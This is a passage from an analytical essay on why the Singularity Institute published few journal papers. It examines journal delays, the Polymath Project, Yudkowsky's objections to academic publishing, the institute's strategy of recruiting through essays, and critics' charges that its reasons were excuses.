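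Looking for papers to cite would also have turned up objections. Philosophers had argued for years about theories like Yudkowsky's, which they call idealised preference theories. One commenter searched for the term and found that some of his own objections to *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* were standard ones. Muehlhauser didn't know whether Yudkowsky could answer them. So some of the hours that he later described as tweaking would have gone into finding out what was wrong with the proposal.

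In December he also said, wrongly, that writers spend most of their time on an article after the journal has accepted it. By his own account in March, the reading, redrafting and consultation all come before submission. Nick Trefethen, the president of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM), wrote in SIAM News (2012) that a journal had just accepted a paper by him and his co-authors, subject to changes that would take them a couple of hours, and had given them six months to make the changes.

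### How long journals took

Trefethen's example also shows that a long delay need not mean much work. Muehlhauser's range of four months to two years for the delay was about right. Björk and Solomon sampled articles published up to the end of 2012, a year after he spoke, and measured the time before and after acceptance separately. The table gives the averages in months for the fields most relevant to the institute and, for comparison, for business and economics, the slowest field.

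| Field | Submission to acceptance | Acceptance to publication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 5.0 | 4.3 | 9.3 |
| Mathematics | 8.2 | 5.1 | 13.3 |
| Social science | 6.2 | 7.9 | 14.1 |
| Arts and humanities | 7.2 | 7.0 | 14.2 |
| Business and economics | 10.8 | 7.0 | 17.7 |
| All nine fields | 6.4 | 5.8 | 12.2 |

The study did not list computer science separately. The standard deviation across all articles was about seven months, so waits of five or nineteen months were not unusual. Four months was possible but optimistic. A commenter on Muehlhauser's April list had put the average wait at well over a year and approaching two, which was roughly right for economics but too long for engineering.

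Figures from single publishers vary more. SIAM's fifteen journals took an average of 12.8 months just to accept a paper, and Trefethen said that mathematics journals were generally slow. IEEE's *Submission and Decision Stats* (2024) reports that one engineering journal took an average of 59 weeks from submission to online publication in 2008 and 33 weeks in 2011. The institute could have chosen a quicker journal. Björk and Solomon found that the wait after acceptance varied mostly from journal to journal. They also found that journals founded as free online publications took only six months in total, though their sample included just seven.

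All these figures leave out time lost to earlier rejections by other journals. A case study in *Scientific Utopia* (2012) includes that time by tracking one research group's articles from their first submission to any journal. The 39 that had reached print took 677 days on average, or about 22 months, and half took more than 564 days. This measure is more realistic for a newcomer, and it puts the typical wait near the top of Muehlhauser's range.

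Philosophy journals reject most of what they receive. Muehlhauser had suggested that the institute aim for the *Journal of Philosophy* after a few successes elsewhere. Authors who reported their submissions to the APA Journal Surveys waited an average of 7.7 months for that journal's first response, and 76% of first responses were rejections. Authors choose whether to report, so these figures may be off, but an ambitious author should still expect to submit more than once.

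Some journals are faster now. The engineering journal had cut its average to 19 weeks by 2024. Philosophy journals took an average of 3.2 months to give a first verdict, according to authors' reports from the preceding five years (American Philosophical Association, 2024), although 15% of those authors had waited more than six months. But *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) still puts the whole process at months to years, with mathematics, computer science and economics at the slow end. Muehlhauser's complaint was sound in 2011 and is only somewhat out of date today.

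The delay didn't by itself justify staying out of journals, since an author can post a preprint while waiting. *The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) suggests that arXiv would have been less successful if journals had been faster. A two-year delay also can't explain ten years without an article. If Yudkowsky had submitted *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* in 2004, it could have been rejected two or three times and still come out before Muehlhauser arrived. Yudkowsky had also accepted longer waits for his book chapters than most journals would have imposed.

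### The Polymath Project

Muehlhauser's model of research without these delays was the Polymath Project, and he read supporters a long passage about it from Michael Nielsen's book *Reinventing Discovery*. In January 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone interested to help him solve a hard problem in the comments on his blog. Nobody commented for seven hours. Then Jozsef Solymosi, a mathematician in British Columbia, suggested an easier variation, and a schoolteacher in Arizona and the mathematician Terence Tao soon joined in. Gowers compared ordinary research to pushing a car and the project to driving one. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers then announced that they had very probably solved the problem.

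The problem concerned the density Hales–Jewett theorem, which is about unavoidable patterns in strings of digits. Take all strings of length *n* made from the digits 1, 2 and 3. A combinatorial line is the set of three strings you get from a template with at least one blank by filling every blank with 1, then with 2, then with 3. The template 1\_3\_, for example, gives 1131, 1232 and 1333. According to the theorem, any selection of a fixed fraction of the strings, even one in a million, must contain a complete line if *n* is large enough. The same holds for larger sets of digits. Mathematicians had known this since 1991, but the proof used advanced methods that didn't show how large *n* had to be. Gowers wanted an elementary proof for the case of three digits, and the group found one that worked for any number of digits.

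Muehlhauser told his supporters that this "is what working for rapid progress on problems rather than for tenure looks like". He said the institute had already done the same, though not quite as fast. Yudkowsky had written some blog posts about open problems in decision theory, and LessWrong readers had proposed solutions and repeatedly improved on them. The work had continued at a workshop and on a mailing list, and none of it had gone through a journal.

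But the Polymath mathematicians did publish in a journal. Gowers declared the problem essentially solved on 10 March 2009, according to a seminar notice from the Institute for Advanced Study. The group posted its paper, *A new proof of the density Hales-Jewett theorem* (2009), as a preprint on 20 October under the collective name D. H. J. Polymath. The final version (2012) appeared in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. When Muehlhauser praised the project in December 2011 for working without regard to tenure, its paper had been public for two years and was months from print.

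Writing the proof up took about six times as long as finding it. This supports Muehlhauser's point about the work that remains once the ideas are there, and the passage he read out mentions months of cleanup. The mathematicians still thought the write-up was worth doing. Because they had discussed everything in the open and then posted a preprint, nobody had to wait for the *Annals* to use the result. Polymath is a good argument for working on a blog, but it gives little reason to skip the formal paper.

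The comparison between Polymath and the decision theory work on LessWrong is also loose. The Polymath group was trying to prove an exact statement, and any participant with enough training could check a proposed step. People on LessWrong were still arguing about what a good decision theory should do, so they had no agreed test for whether a problem was solved. In December 2009 even Wei Dai said that the posts on timeless decision theory gave him an intuitive grasp of it and some research ideas, but not enough detail to look for flaws. Yudkowsky replied that he already knew of a couple of flaws. He had written one central part of the theory as an equation, but hadn't finished formalising one component of that equation. New ideas had appeared quickly on the blog, but without the detail that readers needed to test them. The institute issued a full report on the theory in 2010.

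### "Reality rather than appearances"

Yudkowsky's own objection to academic publishing, which had little to do with delays, came up in the same LessWrong discussion of December 2009. People were discussing his qualifications, including whether he had a relevant degree or had ever published in a mathematics journal. One commenter said everyone should remember the rule of academic research that unpublished work doesn't count.

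Yudkowsky replied on 5 December that a rule like that made him want to walk out on academia entirely, and that he had to work hard to resist. He said he had very little tolerance for "dimwit status games". If a company had applied the rule to its internal journals, he wrote, he would have dismissed its people as idiots and looked for someone more interested in reality than appearances.

He didn't want the whole institute to follow his example, and he was happy for staff who weren't working directly on Friendly AI to try to publish. He thought those who were working on it should have a fairly strict rule of "dealing with reality rather than appearances", because this was a habit of thinking, not something to decide paper by paper. He accepted that he must be losing something by talking only to academics who would discuss a blog post. But enough intelligent people would, so he saw no reason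 not to deal with them instead.

He also gave an example of how the wish to impress can spoil research. Causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action that will have the best effects. Yudkowsky thought its developers had attached Greek letters to ideas they hadn't really made precise. In his view, this made the theory look more finished than it was, so they didn't notice how much work was left, which was partly why they got stuck. He said he could easily have made timeless decision theory look just as formal, but he didn't intend to repeat their mistake.

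This worry is reasonable, because some papers are padded with unnecessary equations. But reviewers who know the subject and ask what each symbol means can also catch false precision. His example shows that academics sometimes fool themselves, but not that they do so more often than people who publish on their own websites, where the author decides when the work is good enough.

His division of labour also had a practical problem. He wanted to leave papers to people who weren't doing the core research, but by his own account only he and Shulman could write them for journals. His rule therefore excluded one of the institute's two potential journal authors, the one whose ideas most needed explaining.

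Two of the replies were mild and partly agreed with him. Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, denied that academia had the rule. He wrote that much influential work had circulated informally, and that publication was mostly a formality for funding and hiring. But he thought other people did need a clear, self-contained explanation that they could follow without a research project of their own, and that someone who had written one could usually publish it too.

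Wei Dai agreed, citing his own experience. He had announced a cryptographic design only on a mailing list and his own web page, and it had still received more than eighty academic citations. But he didn't need outside money, so he could ignore status. The institute depended on donors, few of whom were experts in AI or decision theory, and he asked what besides status they could use to judge it. He thought checking a researcher's publications before giving them money was a rough human way for a group to act rationally.

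Dai's point is the best answer to Yudkowsky in the discussion, because it doesn't require anyone to admire journals. A donor who can't follow the mathematics has to trust someone who can, and an anonymous reviewer with nothing to gain is a better guide than the author's friends. Yudkowsky said the point was fair enough, but that some things had a higher priority, which was why he was writing his book on rationality and not a paper on timeless decision theory. He had dropped his objection in principle, at least as far as donors were concerned, and gone back to arguing that publishing would take resources from more important work.

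### Who the papers were for

In March 2011 Yudkowsky raised a different objection, that journal articles would go to the wrong people. He suggested that publishing a paper in a philosophy journal would let academics discuss it "without losing face", but that you would then have to write a second essay for anyone who actually wanted to understand the ideas. He asked Muehlhauser's readers whether they agreed, and several disagreed. Muehlhauser said he found mainstream philosophy and science much easier to follow than *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, and Yudkowsky conceded that his paper needed rewriting.

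Yudkowsky's bad opinion of philosophy papers came partly from one by David Sobel, which Muehlhauser had linked to, on what people would want if they were fully informed. Yudkowsky had hoped it would help him work out how an AI might extrapolate someone's volition. He gave up after a couple of pages and said he wouldn't read it until somebody produced a "human-readable version". Muehlhauser agreed that the paper was hard going, but said it was one of the major works on the subject and that Bostrom, for one, wrote clearly for journals.

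Yudkowsky then said more generally that the institute cared about two groups, the general public and competent AGI researchers. He thought it could probably ignore anything philosophers had written only for each other. He said there might be a case for reaching those two groups indirectly, by rewriting things in philosophical jargon for journals, but "this is not, in fact, the end goal".

Muehlhauser answered that the AGI researchers were the people who read *IEEE Intelligent Systems* and *Minds and Machines*. He said the institute should write in the style of those journals if it wanted to reach them. He added that people who worked on decision theory, which the institute hoped to use in Friendly AI, were scattered across the philosophy journals. Neither man offered readership figures, so both were guessing.

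Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser may have been talking about different people. Yudkowsky probably thought of a competent AGI researcher as someone who might build an AGI, and he had said a year earlier that startups and hedge funds were the most likely builders. Their programmers may not have read either journal. Muehlhauser meant academics who already wrote about machine ethics, and they were better placed to improve the institute's theory than to put it into practice.

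Another commenter doubted that language or venue was keeping those academics away. *Time* magazine had mentioned that the institute wanted to build Friendly AI, and the commenter expected a curious specialist to look it up. Muehlhauser replied that academics always have more to read than they have time for, so they use peer review as a filter. They might start *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, recognise an idealised preference theory that didn't respond to any of the usual objections, and stop. He thought they would be missing something valuable, but he sympathised. A reader who does this isn't playing a status game, and Yudkowsky had done much the same when he abandoned Sobel's paper after two pages.

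The case for journals is weaker when the audience is the general public, because few people outside universities read them, while Yudkowsky's essays were free and written for anyone. A journal article could reach the public only through people who trusted it, such as reporters, teachers or officials. One commenter argued roughly that if philosophers took the institute seriously, people who respected philosophers would too.

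### What reviewers add

So far both sides had mostly treated peer review as a way to impress readers. A commenter on the April list argued that it also improves papers. Reviewers return a good paper with detailed criticisms and suggestions, and it will probably be very good by the time it is published. Review also keeps authors honest, because someone who posts a paper on their own site can exaggerate, misdescribe opponents or cite only the work that suits them.

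Trefethen, who had no stake in this dispute, also wrote that revision often strengthens a paper significantly. In philosophy the benefit is less reliable. Only 67% of authors who reported to the American Philosophical Association received any comments from reviewers, and they rated the comments 3.4 out of 5 on average. *Synthese* sent comments on 99% of submissions and *Philosophers' Imprint* on 31%. These figures are from 2019 to 2023, but they suggest that an author who mainly wanted criticism could have improved the odds of getting it by choosing the right journal.

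Others on the April thread argued about whether good work needs review. One commenter quoted a speaker at a sceptics' conference who had said that unpublished work might be correct but wasn't science. Another brought up Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, only on arXiv, in 2002 and 2003. A third pointed out that refereed accounts of the proof had since appeared, and that the Clay prize for the problem required a solution to stand unchallenged in refereed form for some years.

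Perelman's case shows that a result can matter without being published in a journal. But mathematicians already knew of Perelman, and he had written a proof they could check line by line. One commenter wondered whether anyone would have noticed it if he had been "some guy" with no reputation. Yudkowsky had no reputation among academic philosophers or mathematicians, and even sympathetic readers found much of his work hard to check because of its form. He needed a journal's approval less than the detailed criticism a reviewer might have sent him.

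## The third reason: recruiting came first

In December 2009 Yudkowsky told Wei Dai that his book on rationality had a higher priority than a paper on timeless decision theory. Although he thought the future might depend on AI research, he also thought that hardly anyone could do it, and that he first had to find or train the people who could.

### The plan

Yudkowsky described the change in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes*, an essay he wrote for LessWrong in 2009. After "years of bogging down", he said, he had turned in exasperation to creating rationalists, meaning people who had learned to think unusually clearly. He planned to write about rationality for a wide audience, expecting some readers to become interested in Friendly AI. The institute would build a team from the ablest of them and then start the research in earnest. He said it was fine that not all the rationalists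 he created would be interested in his own project.

Muehlhauser explained in his December 2011 video answers why the institute looked for mathematicians by writing about clear thinking. Nobody can run a dozen intelligence explosions and learn from the failures, so researchers have to reach the right answer before any experiment can correct them. He thought this made ordinary biases much more dangerous than they are in other sciences. He also said people had to get past some common false beliefs before they could see the problem.

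The team itself could be tiny. In his January 2010 video answers, Yudkowsky said that saving the world would come down, metaphorically, to "nine people and a brain in a box in a basement", with everything else feeding into that. When a reader asked what would happen to the research if a meteorite killed him, he said that Herreshoff would have the job of recognising another Yudkowsky if one turned up, and that he didn't know of anyone else who could take over, "or I'd be working with them".

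On these assumptions, the plan makes sense. If Yudkowsky gave up five years of research to write, one recruit who did equally good research for five years would make up the loss, as would two who were half as good. Any research beyond that would be a gain. One LessWrong reader defended him with a much more generous hypothetical, in which every six months of blogging led ten smart people to work on the problem, or a hundred over five years.

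The calculation leaves out the risk of starting late. Yudkowsky told the same 2010 audience that this was "crunch time" for the human species, and five years could matter a great deal if someone else was close to building an unsafe AGI. Still, a plan that needs only one or two good recruits to break even isn't foolish.

### Essays, a book and a house in Santa Clara

Yudkowsky began the essays on Overcoming Bias, a group blog written mainly by him and the economist Robin Hanson. The blog opened in November 2006, according to the EA Forum. He later moved his posts to LessWrong to give the new site its first content. For much of this time he tried to write a post a day. By August 2011, LessWrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month and local groups in over two dozen places, according to the Singularity Institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011).

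The book went less well. In January 2010, Yudkowsky said he hadn't started writing it, about a month after he had given the book as his reason for not writing the decision theory paper. He was using mind-mapping software to work out what he had already said in the essays and how the points fitted together. He said he was "unacceptably slow" at writing anything he didn't have to post every day, and hoped careful planning would help.

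By the time the staff spoke to Karnofsky in February 2011, the book had become two. According to the strategic plan, the books would reach new audiences, possibly including the technical researchers the institute needed. Yudkowsky would then go back to Friendly AI research, and the institute expected to manage this without raising more money than it already did.

While working on the book, he also wrote a long report on decision theory, which the institute issued in 2010. At most, the book kept him from turning that report into a journal article.

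The visiting fellows programme recruited people more directly. In the summer of 2009, fifteen LessWrong readers lived and worked together in a house in Santa Clara. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* then invited others to apply at any time. The projects on offer included decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", so the organisers evidently considered the danger reason when choosing work for newcomers. In early 2011 the fellows were trying to model friendliness and to formalise a decision theory related to Yudkowsky's, and were thinking about why humans have seen no sign of alien civilisations.

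The fellows programme cost about $180,000 a year, more than a third of the institute's spending. Adding Yudkowsky's $80,000 salary, because he was writing the books, brings the total to about half. Some of this money paid for research, since the programme also supported de Blanc and Rayhawk, but the spending clearly shows that the institute was trying to recruit. The staff told Karnofsky that the programme had almost paid for itself in donations. It closed at the end of March 2011, and a ten-week Rationality Boot Camp replaced it that summer.

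### What Shulman told Wei Dai

Shulman gave the recruiting reason most fully in a comment on LessWrong on 11 November 2011. Muehlhauser had just become executive director and had asked for questions, and a reader called quartz asked what he would do about the institute's lack of rigour. Quartz added that essentially no academics believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Yudkowsky had recently said that most of what you need to know to build a Friendly AI is a rigorous understanding of AGI. Quartz argued that, if so, AI researchers should be able to recognise good work by the institute, and that they didn't.

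Shulman disputed the claim about academics. He said the philosopher David Chalmers considered the decision theory work a major advance but was frustrated that the institute hadn't done more to tell specialists about it. Evan Williams, by then a philosophy professor at Purdue, had named Mill's *On Liberty*, Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as inspirations for his dissertation. Several others, including Bostrom, had said that the institute's work helped their own. Shulman admitted that these people were a minority and that nobody on the institute's staff had a PhD.

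Shulman then turned to research on AGI itself. He said that Yudkowsky had done most of it and Herreshoff some, but that Yudkowsky had been busy for several years with the two blogs and the book, "in part to recruit a more substantial team for this". Yudkowsky was also reluctant to release work that he thought relevant to building AGI. Shulman concluded that recruiting problems and the policy of secrecy seemed to be the big issues. He did not mention slow journals or the effort of writing for them.

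Wei Dai asked how the recruiting was going. As far as he could tell, Yudkowsky's years of essays had not produced "even a single full-time FAI [Friendly AI] researcher" for the institute, though he thought a few people were almost certainly doing more and better research on the subject than they would have done without the essays. He asked whether the institute had expected this, whether it was the beginning of a snowball effect or the blogs had already done about as much as they could, and what the staff now expected from the book.

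Shulman didn't dispute the figure of zero. He said that growing numbers of very talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest or real commitment, and that some had started PhDs in AI, but that the institute had no core team or research programme for them to join. He said Yudkowsky would return to AI full time after the book and take people on. Shulman was fairly confident that, with enough money, he could put together a competent team from people he already knew, some with doctorates from the best departments or one-in-100,000 results in mathematics contests.

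He was less sure that the institute could attract a large share of the best talent working on AGI. He noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates. To approach that, the institute would have to recruit much better, perhaps with the help of a successful book, prominent endorsements or an established team that people wanted to join.

Dai remarked that Shulman had not answered his questions directly, but that things seemed to be going more or less as expected. That was generous, since Shulman had given no target or date, so nobody could tell whether the plan was late. The cause of the delay, by Shulman's account, is also surprising. The essays had already attracted able people, but they had nothing to join because the man who would lead the research was still writing to attract more.

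The institute may have had a good reason to recruit slowly for secret work on AGI, but a paper on decision theory or the risks of an arms race didn't need such a carefully chosen author. Dai worried that even a world-class team might do more harm than good, by leaking its advances or by building an AI that it wrongly believed was Friendly. Shulman replied that he would put more weight on the team's rationality, motives and culture than on its scientific talent. He wanted people who would drop a design if they couldn't show that it was safe. Finding people like that takes longer than finding good mathematicians, and publishing essays on how to change your mind is a reasonable way to do it.

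### Changes of direction

When Karnofsky interviewed the staff in February 2011, they also blamed their thin record on "a lot of changing paths", such as Yudkowsky's decision to abandon the programming language Flare.

There had certainly been many changes. *The Plan to Singularity*, which Yudkowsky wrote before the institute existed, proposed starting a whole AI industry and developing AI by open-source methods. A note added later says that much of the document became obsolete after the institute opened in July 2000, because the institute now intended a private team to design the AI. Yudkowsky then realised that a powerful AI would not be safe by default. In 2010 he admitted that he had kept urging people to rush ahead and write code for some time afterwards, when he should have replanned everything from scratch. He dated his serious work on probability theory to around the end of 2004,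 and he began blogging in 2006.

Someone who keeps abandoning projects will finish fewer of them, and Flare might have become the sort of achievement Karnofsky was asking for. But abandoned projects explain the lack of papers less well. Researchers often change direction, and they publish as they go partly so that others can use the work from a dropped project. Yudkowsky did write long reports, but he put them on the institute's own website. The explanation also covers only the early years. From late 2006 to 2011 the institute kept to one plan, recruiting, and still published nothing in a journal.

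### Papers waiting for writers

Muehlhauser was short of writers for the 30 to 40 papers he thought were waiting to be written. In his December 2011 answers, he repeatedly gave out his email address, hoping to hear from people who could turn blog posts, emails and conversations into papers. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar*, a LessWrong post, also argued that a hundred or so good papers in the right journals could persuade many AI researchers to take safety seriously, but that neither the institute nor anyone else had the staff, expertise and money to produce them.

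If the backlog was 35 papers and each needed 60 hours of preparation for a journal, the work would have taken 2,100 hours, or about one working year for one person. The 60 hours is an assumption, since nobody recorded the real figure, and it is probably too low because it covers only polishing a finished draft. The table shows the results if each paper takes longer, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and Salamon's salary of $36,000.

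| Assumed hours per paper | Work included | Total hours for 35 papers | Working years | Salary cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Preparing a finished draft for a journal | 2,100 | about 1 | $38,000 |
| 200 | The same, with more revision and reading | 7,000 | 3.5 | $126,000 |
| 400 | The same, and writing the first draft | 14,000 | 7 | $252,000 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because Muehlhauser was talking about papers that no one had written yet. Even at 400 hours per paper, one full-time writer could have finished about five a year. The number of papers matters less than the hours each one takes, since 30 papers at that rate would take six years and 40 would take eight.

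But Salamon's salary was low, and an outside academic would have cost more. The institute later gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs a $20,000 grant to write an introductory paper on timeless decision theory. At that price, 35 papers would have cost $700,000, as much as the institute's highest estimate of its annual income. One such paper a year would have taken about 4% of its spending.

So the institute did face a shortage, partly of money but mainly of people who could write for journals, as Yudkowsky and Shulman could. More recruiting might have solved this, but the institute's recruiting had a different aim. Essays on rationality and a novel about Harry Potter attract people who like ideas and argue well online, and few of them will have read hundreds of articles in the philosophy of mind. Muehlhauser, who came from LessWrong, had read that many, but the institute made him executive director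 within months, and he told supporters that the research team "took a hit" as a result.

The lack of writers also made recruiting harder. One supporter asked what the institute would do with a mathematician as good as Terence Tao who offered to work for free. Muehlhauser listed several open problems and said the institute would really like to explain them in full technical detail, but was short of the researchers and money to do so. A mathematician who volunteered at the time would have had to start with an interview and a recorded talk.

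### What recruiting had produced by 2013

The plan did best at raising money, though its greatest success was unintended. While he was supposed to be writing the rationality book, Yudkowsky was also using his spare time to write *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long online novel in which Harry investigates magic like a scientist. Muehlhauser hadn't expected much from it, but in December 2011 he estimated that it was responsible for "perhaps ¼ or ⅕" of the money from that summer's fundraising drive. He said it had also brought several valuable people into the community.

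He didn't explain how he had arrived at this share, and it is probably hard to measure. Many of the novel's readers also read LessWrong, and some of them might have given anyway. The estimate is plausible, though, and a few hundred readers giving modest sums would have been useful to an institute that relied heavily on Thiel, whose $250,000 made up between 36% and 50% of its income in the year before the GiveWell interview. In its strategic plan, the institute called the rationality community a critical source of funding and talent, and hoped that the community would make it less dependent on a few sources.

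Recruiting also brought in staff. Muehlhauser thought he wasn't special enough to apply even for an unpaid fellowship, but Louie Helm, a volunteer, talked him into it over Skype. The institute hired Helm to run its fundraising at about the time it hired Muehlhauser and Shulman as researchers. Some of its unpaid research associates came from the decision theory discussions on LessWrong. These people made the institute better organised and more productive, and several of them wrote papers, but few of them were the Friendly AI researchers Yudkowsky had set out to find.

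Yudkowsky had put the book ahead of the decision theory paper, but it never appeared in the form he planned. He later said that test readers had found the drafts unexciting, and he suspected that his best writing had gone into the first 63 chapters of the novel. There was also less reason to finish the book because the novel and the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate organisation set up to teach rationality, had done much of what he wanted it to do. The institute briefly hired two other writers to help, without success. *Rationality: A-Z*, the book that eventually came out, is an edited collection of the blog posts he had written by 2009.

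The institute put off a paper it could have published to work on a book that failed. Nobody could have known in 2009 that the book would fail, so its failure doesn't make the original decision wrong. But the staff had some warning, because Yudkowsky had said at the start that he was very slow at writing books.

The research eventually picked up. The workshops behind the 2013 paper on tiling agents were much closer to the third step of the plan than anything the institute had done in 2011. But Yudkowsky's co-author was Herreshoff, who had already been working with him in 2009, and the few workshop guests did not make up a full-time team. When Muehlhauser wrote *Building toward a Friendly AI team* in June 2012, the team did not yet exist. He wanted to attract and develop "superhero mathematicians" who were brilliant, trustworthy and deeply worried about AI. He no longer thought it obvious that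 the institute should host the team, but he thought looking for such people would reduce the risk either way.

If one or two good researchers who would not otherwise have worked on the problem were enough to justify the plan, it had probably succeeded by 2013, because Dai was surely right that the essays had led some people to do research outside the institute. It had produced very little compared with the hypothetical hundred, or the team Shulman hoped for. It also took most of the working time of the one person who, by the institute's account, could lead the research.

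By then the institute had begun to think differently about recruiting. In the *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, one speaker said that technical work seemed to attract the cleverest people more easily than strategy research did. Some people who came to the technical workshops were joining a reading group on Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence*, so that they would also think about the wider problem. This reversed the order Yudkowsky had hoped for, in which essays would draw people in and research would follow.

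## The critics' case: the reasons were excuses

The danger, effort and recruiting reasons each explain why a research organisation might have no work to show. Critics replied that people with no results would give the same reasons, so outsiders couldn't tell from them whether any hidden work existed.

Good reasons for not publishing can cancel the bad impression that silence makes, but they are not evidence that anyone has found anything. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider initially gives a group like the institute a 30% chance of having important results. Suppose also that half of the groups with results, and 95% of the groups without any, go ten years without a journal article. After ten years of silence, the chance falls to about 18%. If the staff then explain themselves so convincingly that the outsider expects every group with results to stay silent, the chance rises only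 to 31%.

Critics who called the reasons excuses could have meant that the institute had no results to publish, that it had results but its staff lacked the skill or discipline to write them up, or that the staff could write papers but avoided a test they might fail. None of these requires anyone to have lied, since people often believe their own excuses. But the difference matters to donors. A donor who thinks the institute has no results should give elsewhere, one who thinks its staff can't write papers should pay for a writer, and one who thinks the staff are avoiding tests should make the next donation depend on their taking one.

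### "Artists ship"

In December 2009, the LessWrong commenter CronoDAS wrote that unpublished work doesn't count. CronoDAS thought Yudkowsky was a brilliant blogger but had seen no evidence that Yudkowsky had done anything else of value, and so didn't blame people who accused him of having done nothing.

In another comment, CronoDAS wrote that real artists "ship", meaning they finish and release their work, and that Yudkowsky hadn't. CronoDAS called timeless decision theory "vaporware", the software industry's word for a product that is announced but never delivered. CronoDAS argued that an advance nobody had written down might as well not exist, and asked what great work Yudkowsky would leave behind if a bus hit him the next day, and whether the institute had something in a vault or it was all in his head.

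That last complaint applies even if the results were real, because an idea doesn't make anyone safer if it is lost when its author dies. The danger of publishing doesn't justify leaving a result unwritten, since someone who is afraid to publish it can still write it down for colleagues.

But CronoDAS was wrong to say that the theory wasn't even on a web page. Yudkowsky had already posted an outline of it, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The theory is meant for cases such as Newcomb's problem, in which someone has predicted your choice and already rewarded or punished you for it. Yudkowsky's agent draws a diagram of what causes what that includes the still unknown output of its own decision procedure. It then works out what would follow from each possible output and picks the best. Yudkowsky referred readers to the philosophical literature on Newcomb's problem and to Judea Pearl's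 work on causes for background.

Yudkowsky replied that any competent philosopher who had read those books could reconstruct the theory. He had explained some of his ideas to people who were interested, and he regarded anything beyond that as publicity. He also said that his agent has to reason about the results of computations it hasn't run, which he could describe informally but didn't know how to make as precise as Pearl's work. As it stood, even Wei Dai couldn't check the theory for flaws.

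So Yudkowsky had a real idea, a public outline and an unfinished theory. This is more than CronoDAS gave him credit for, but less than he claimed elsewhere on LessWrong, where he called Newcomb's problem solved apart from a couple of leftover difficulties. He wrote more than a hundred pages about the idea in a report that the institute issued in 2010. The claim that there were no results is therefore wrong about decision theory, although it could still be right about the work with Herreshoff that nobody else has seen.

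### Questions about rigour

The LessWrong user quartz raised the matter again in November 2011, in a question to Muehlhauser titled *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*. In quartz's view, the publications on the institute's website, including the one on decision theory, were mostly high-level arguments, leaving AI researchers no technical work to judge.

A reader asked which research anyone had observed closely enough to call high-quality. James Miller, who taught game theory and was writing a book on the Singularity, replied that he had read most of Yudkowsky's writings and had an extremely high opinion of them. He also praised Shulman's paper on arms races. Everything he named was public, so his praise isn't evidence about the quality of unpublished work. Another commenter was less impressed even with the public work, writing that the results "we've got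 so far" in decision theory were so tenuous that they mainly helped to state the problem more clearly.

Wei Dai, one of the institute's most sympathetic critics, used the word "excuse" in the same discussion. He had asked Muehlhauser to publish more of the thinking behind the institute's strategy. Muehlhauser answered that he would learn more from an hour each with Paul Christiano and Nick Bostrom than from four hours writing something up for passers-by. Dai said this reminded him of Yudkowsky's excuse for not posting his decision theory, that it would take a long series of posts. He thought Muehlhauser might be overestimating the difficulty in the same way. Once people discussed decision theory on LessWrong, they made progress, and some of them became the institute's research associates.

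This is good evidence for the critics, because Dai was comparing the excuse with what happened afterwards. Yudkowsky had thought that explaining the theory would be a big job, but a short outline was enough to get other people working on it. This suggests that the staff were too quick to decide that an explanation would take more effort than it was worth. It doesn't show that Yudkowsky was insincere, since people both overestimate and underestimate how much effort writing takes.

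In his video reply to quartz that December, Muehlhauser defended the institute's decision not to push harder to publish in journals. A commenter replied that as long as the institute produced no credible documents showing rigorous progress, people would think it lacked rigour, and outsiders might worry that those people were right. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, said he couldn't agree more and that he talked almost non-stop inside the institute about the need to publish its research. He defended choosing working papers over journals, but never claimed that it was fine to publish little.

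In a follow-up question later that month, a reader noted that Muehlhauser had said in the video that journals might be a waste of time, that the institute would keep its AGI research secret, and that it preferred problems in mathematics and philosophy to experiments. The reader asked what the institute actually did, other than grow, and argued that either it was doing no AGI research or the research was so secret that nobody could judge its progress.

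This was a fair summary of the difficulty. Reviewers can find mistakes in a paper, other researchers can find them in anything public, and experiments can show that an idea is wrong. A group might reasonably skip any one of these checks, but if it skips all three, it can rely only on its own opinion of its work.

Muehlhauser answered early in 2012 that this was his own biggest concern. He said the institute had a problem because so much of its recent work was invisible. The researchers had done "a ton of work" that they hadn't written up. Yudkowsky's books weren't out, he and Salamon were designing a course on rationality, and Shulman was advising people on philanthropy. Supporters could see only the Singularity Summit, a few papers a year, some web pages and blog posts, and a couple of training camps, which Muehlhauser said wasn't good enough. He promised several book chapters and articles,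 and an outline of the field's open problems.

A reader objected that the institute still hadn't said what the research was. Even if the research had to stay secret, the reader argued, the institute could name the subproblems it had made progress on or list the titles of the papers in preparation. Muehlhauser replied that Friendly AI was the part they mostly hadn't written up, and that he didn't think most of the research had to be secret. After the reader pressed him again, he gave a few examples, including the use of recent neuroscience to work out how an AI might extract people's preferences from what is known about their brains. He said none of the examples would surprise people who followed every mailing list and LessWrong post or talked regularly with the staff.

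The exchange makes it less likely that the institute had nothing, since Muehlhauser could name topics when someone insisted. It also makes secret breakthroughs less likely, at least in the work he was describing. If regular readers already knew about the progress, the institute mainly lacked a finished account of it. That fits the version of the charge in which the staff had ideas but didn't write them up.

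### Karnofsky's complaint about tests

Karnofsky's May 2012 post went further because he was deciding whether to recommend the institute to donors. He showed a draft to Muehlhauser, who commented that the complaints were either correct, especially about the institute's past competence, or wrong but not yet clearly answered in writing. Because the post was long, one reader reposted the part about the organisation as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* to make the discussion easier to follow.

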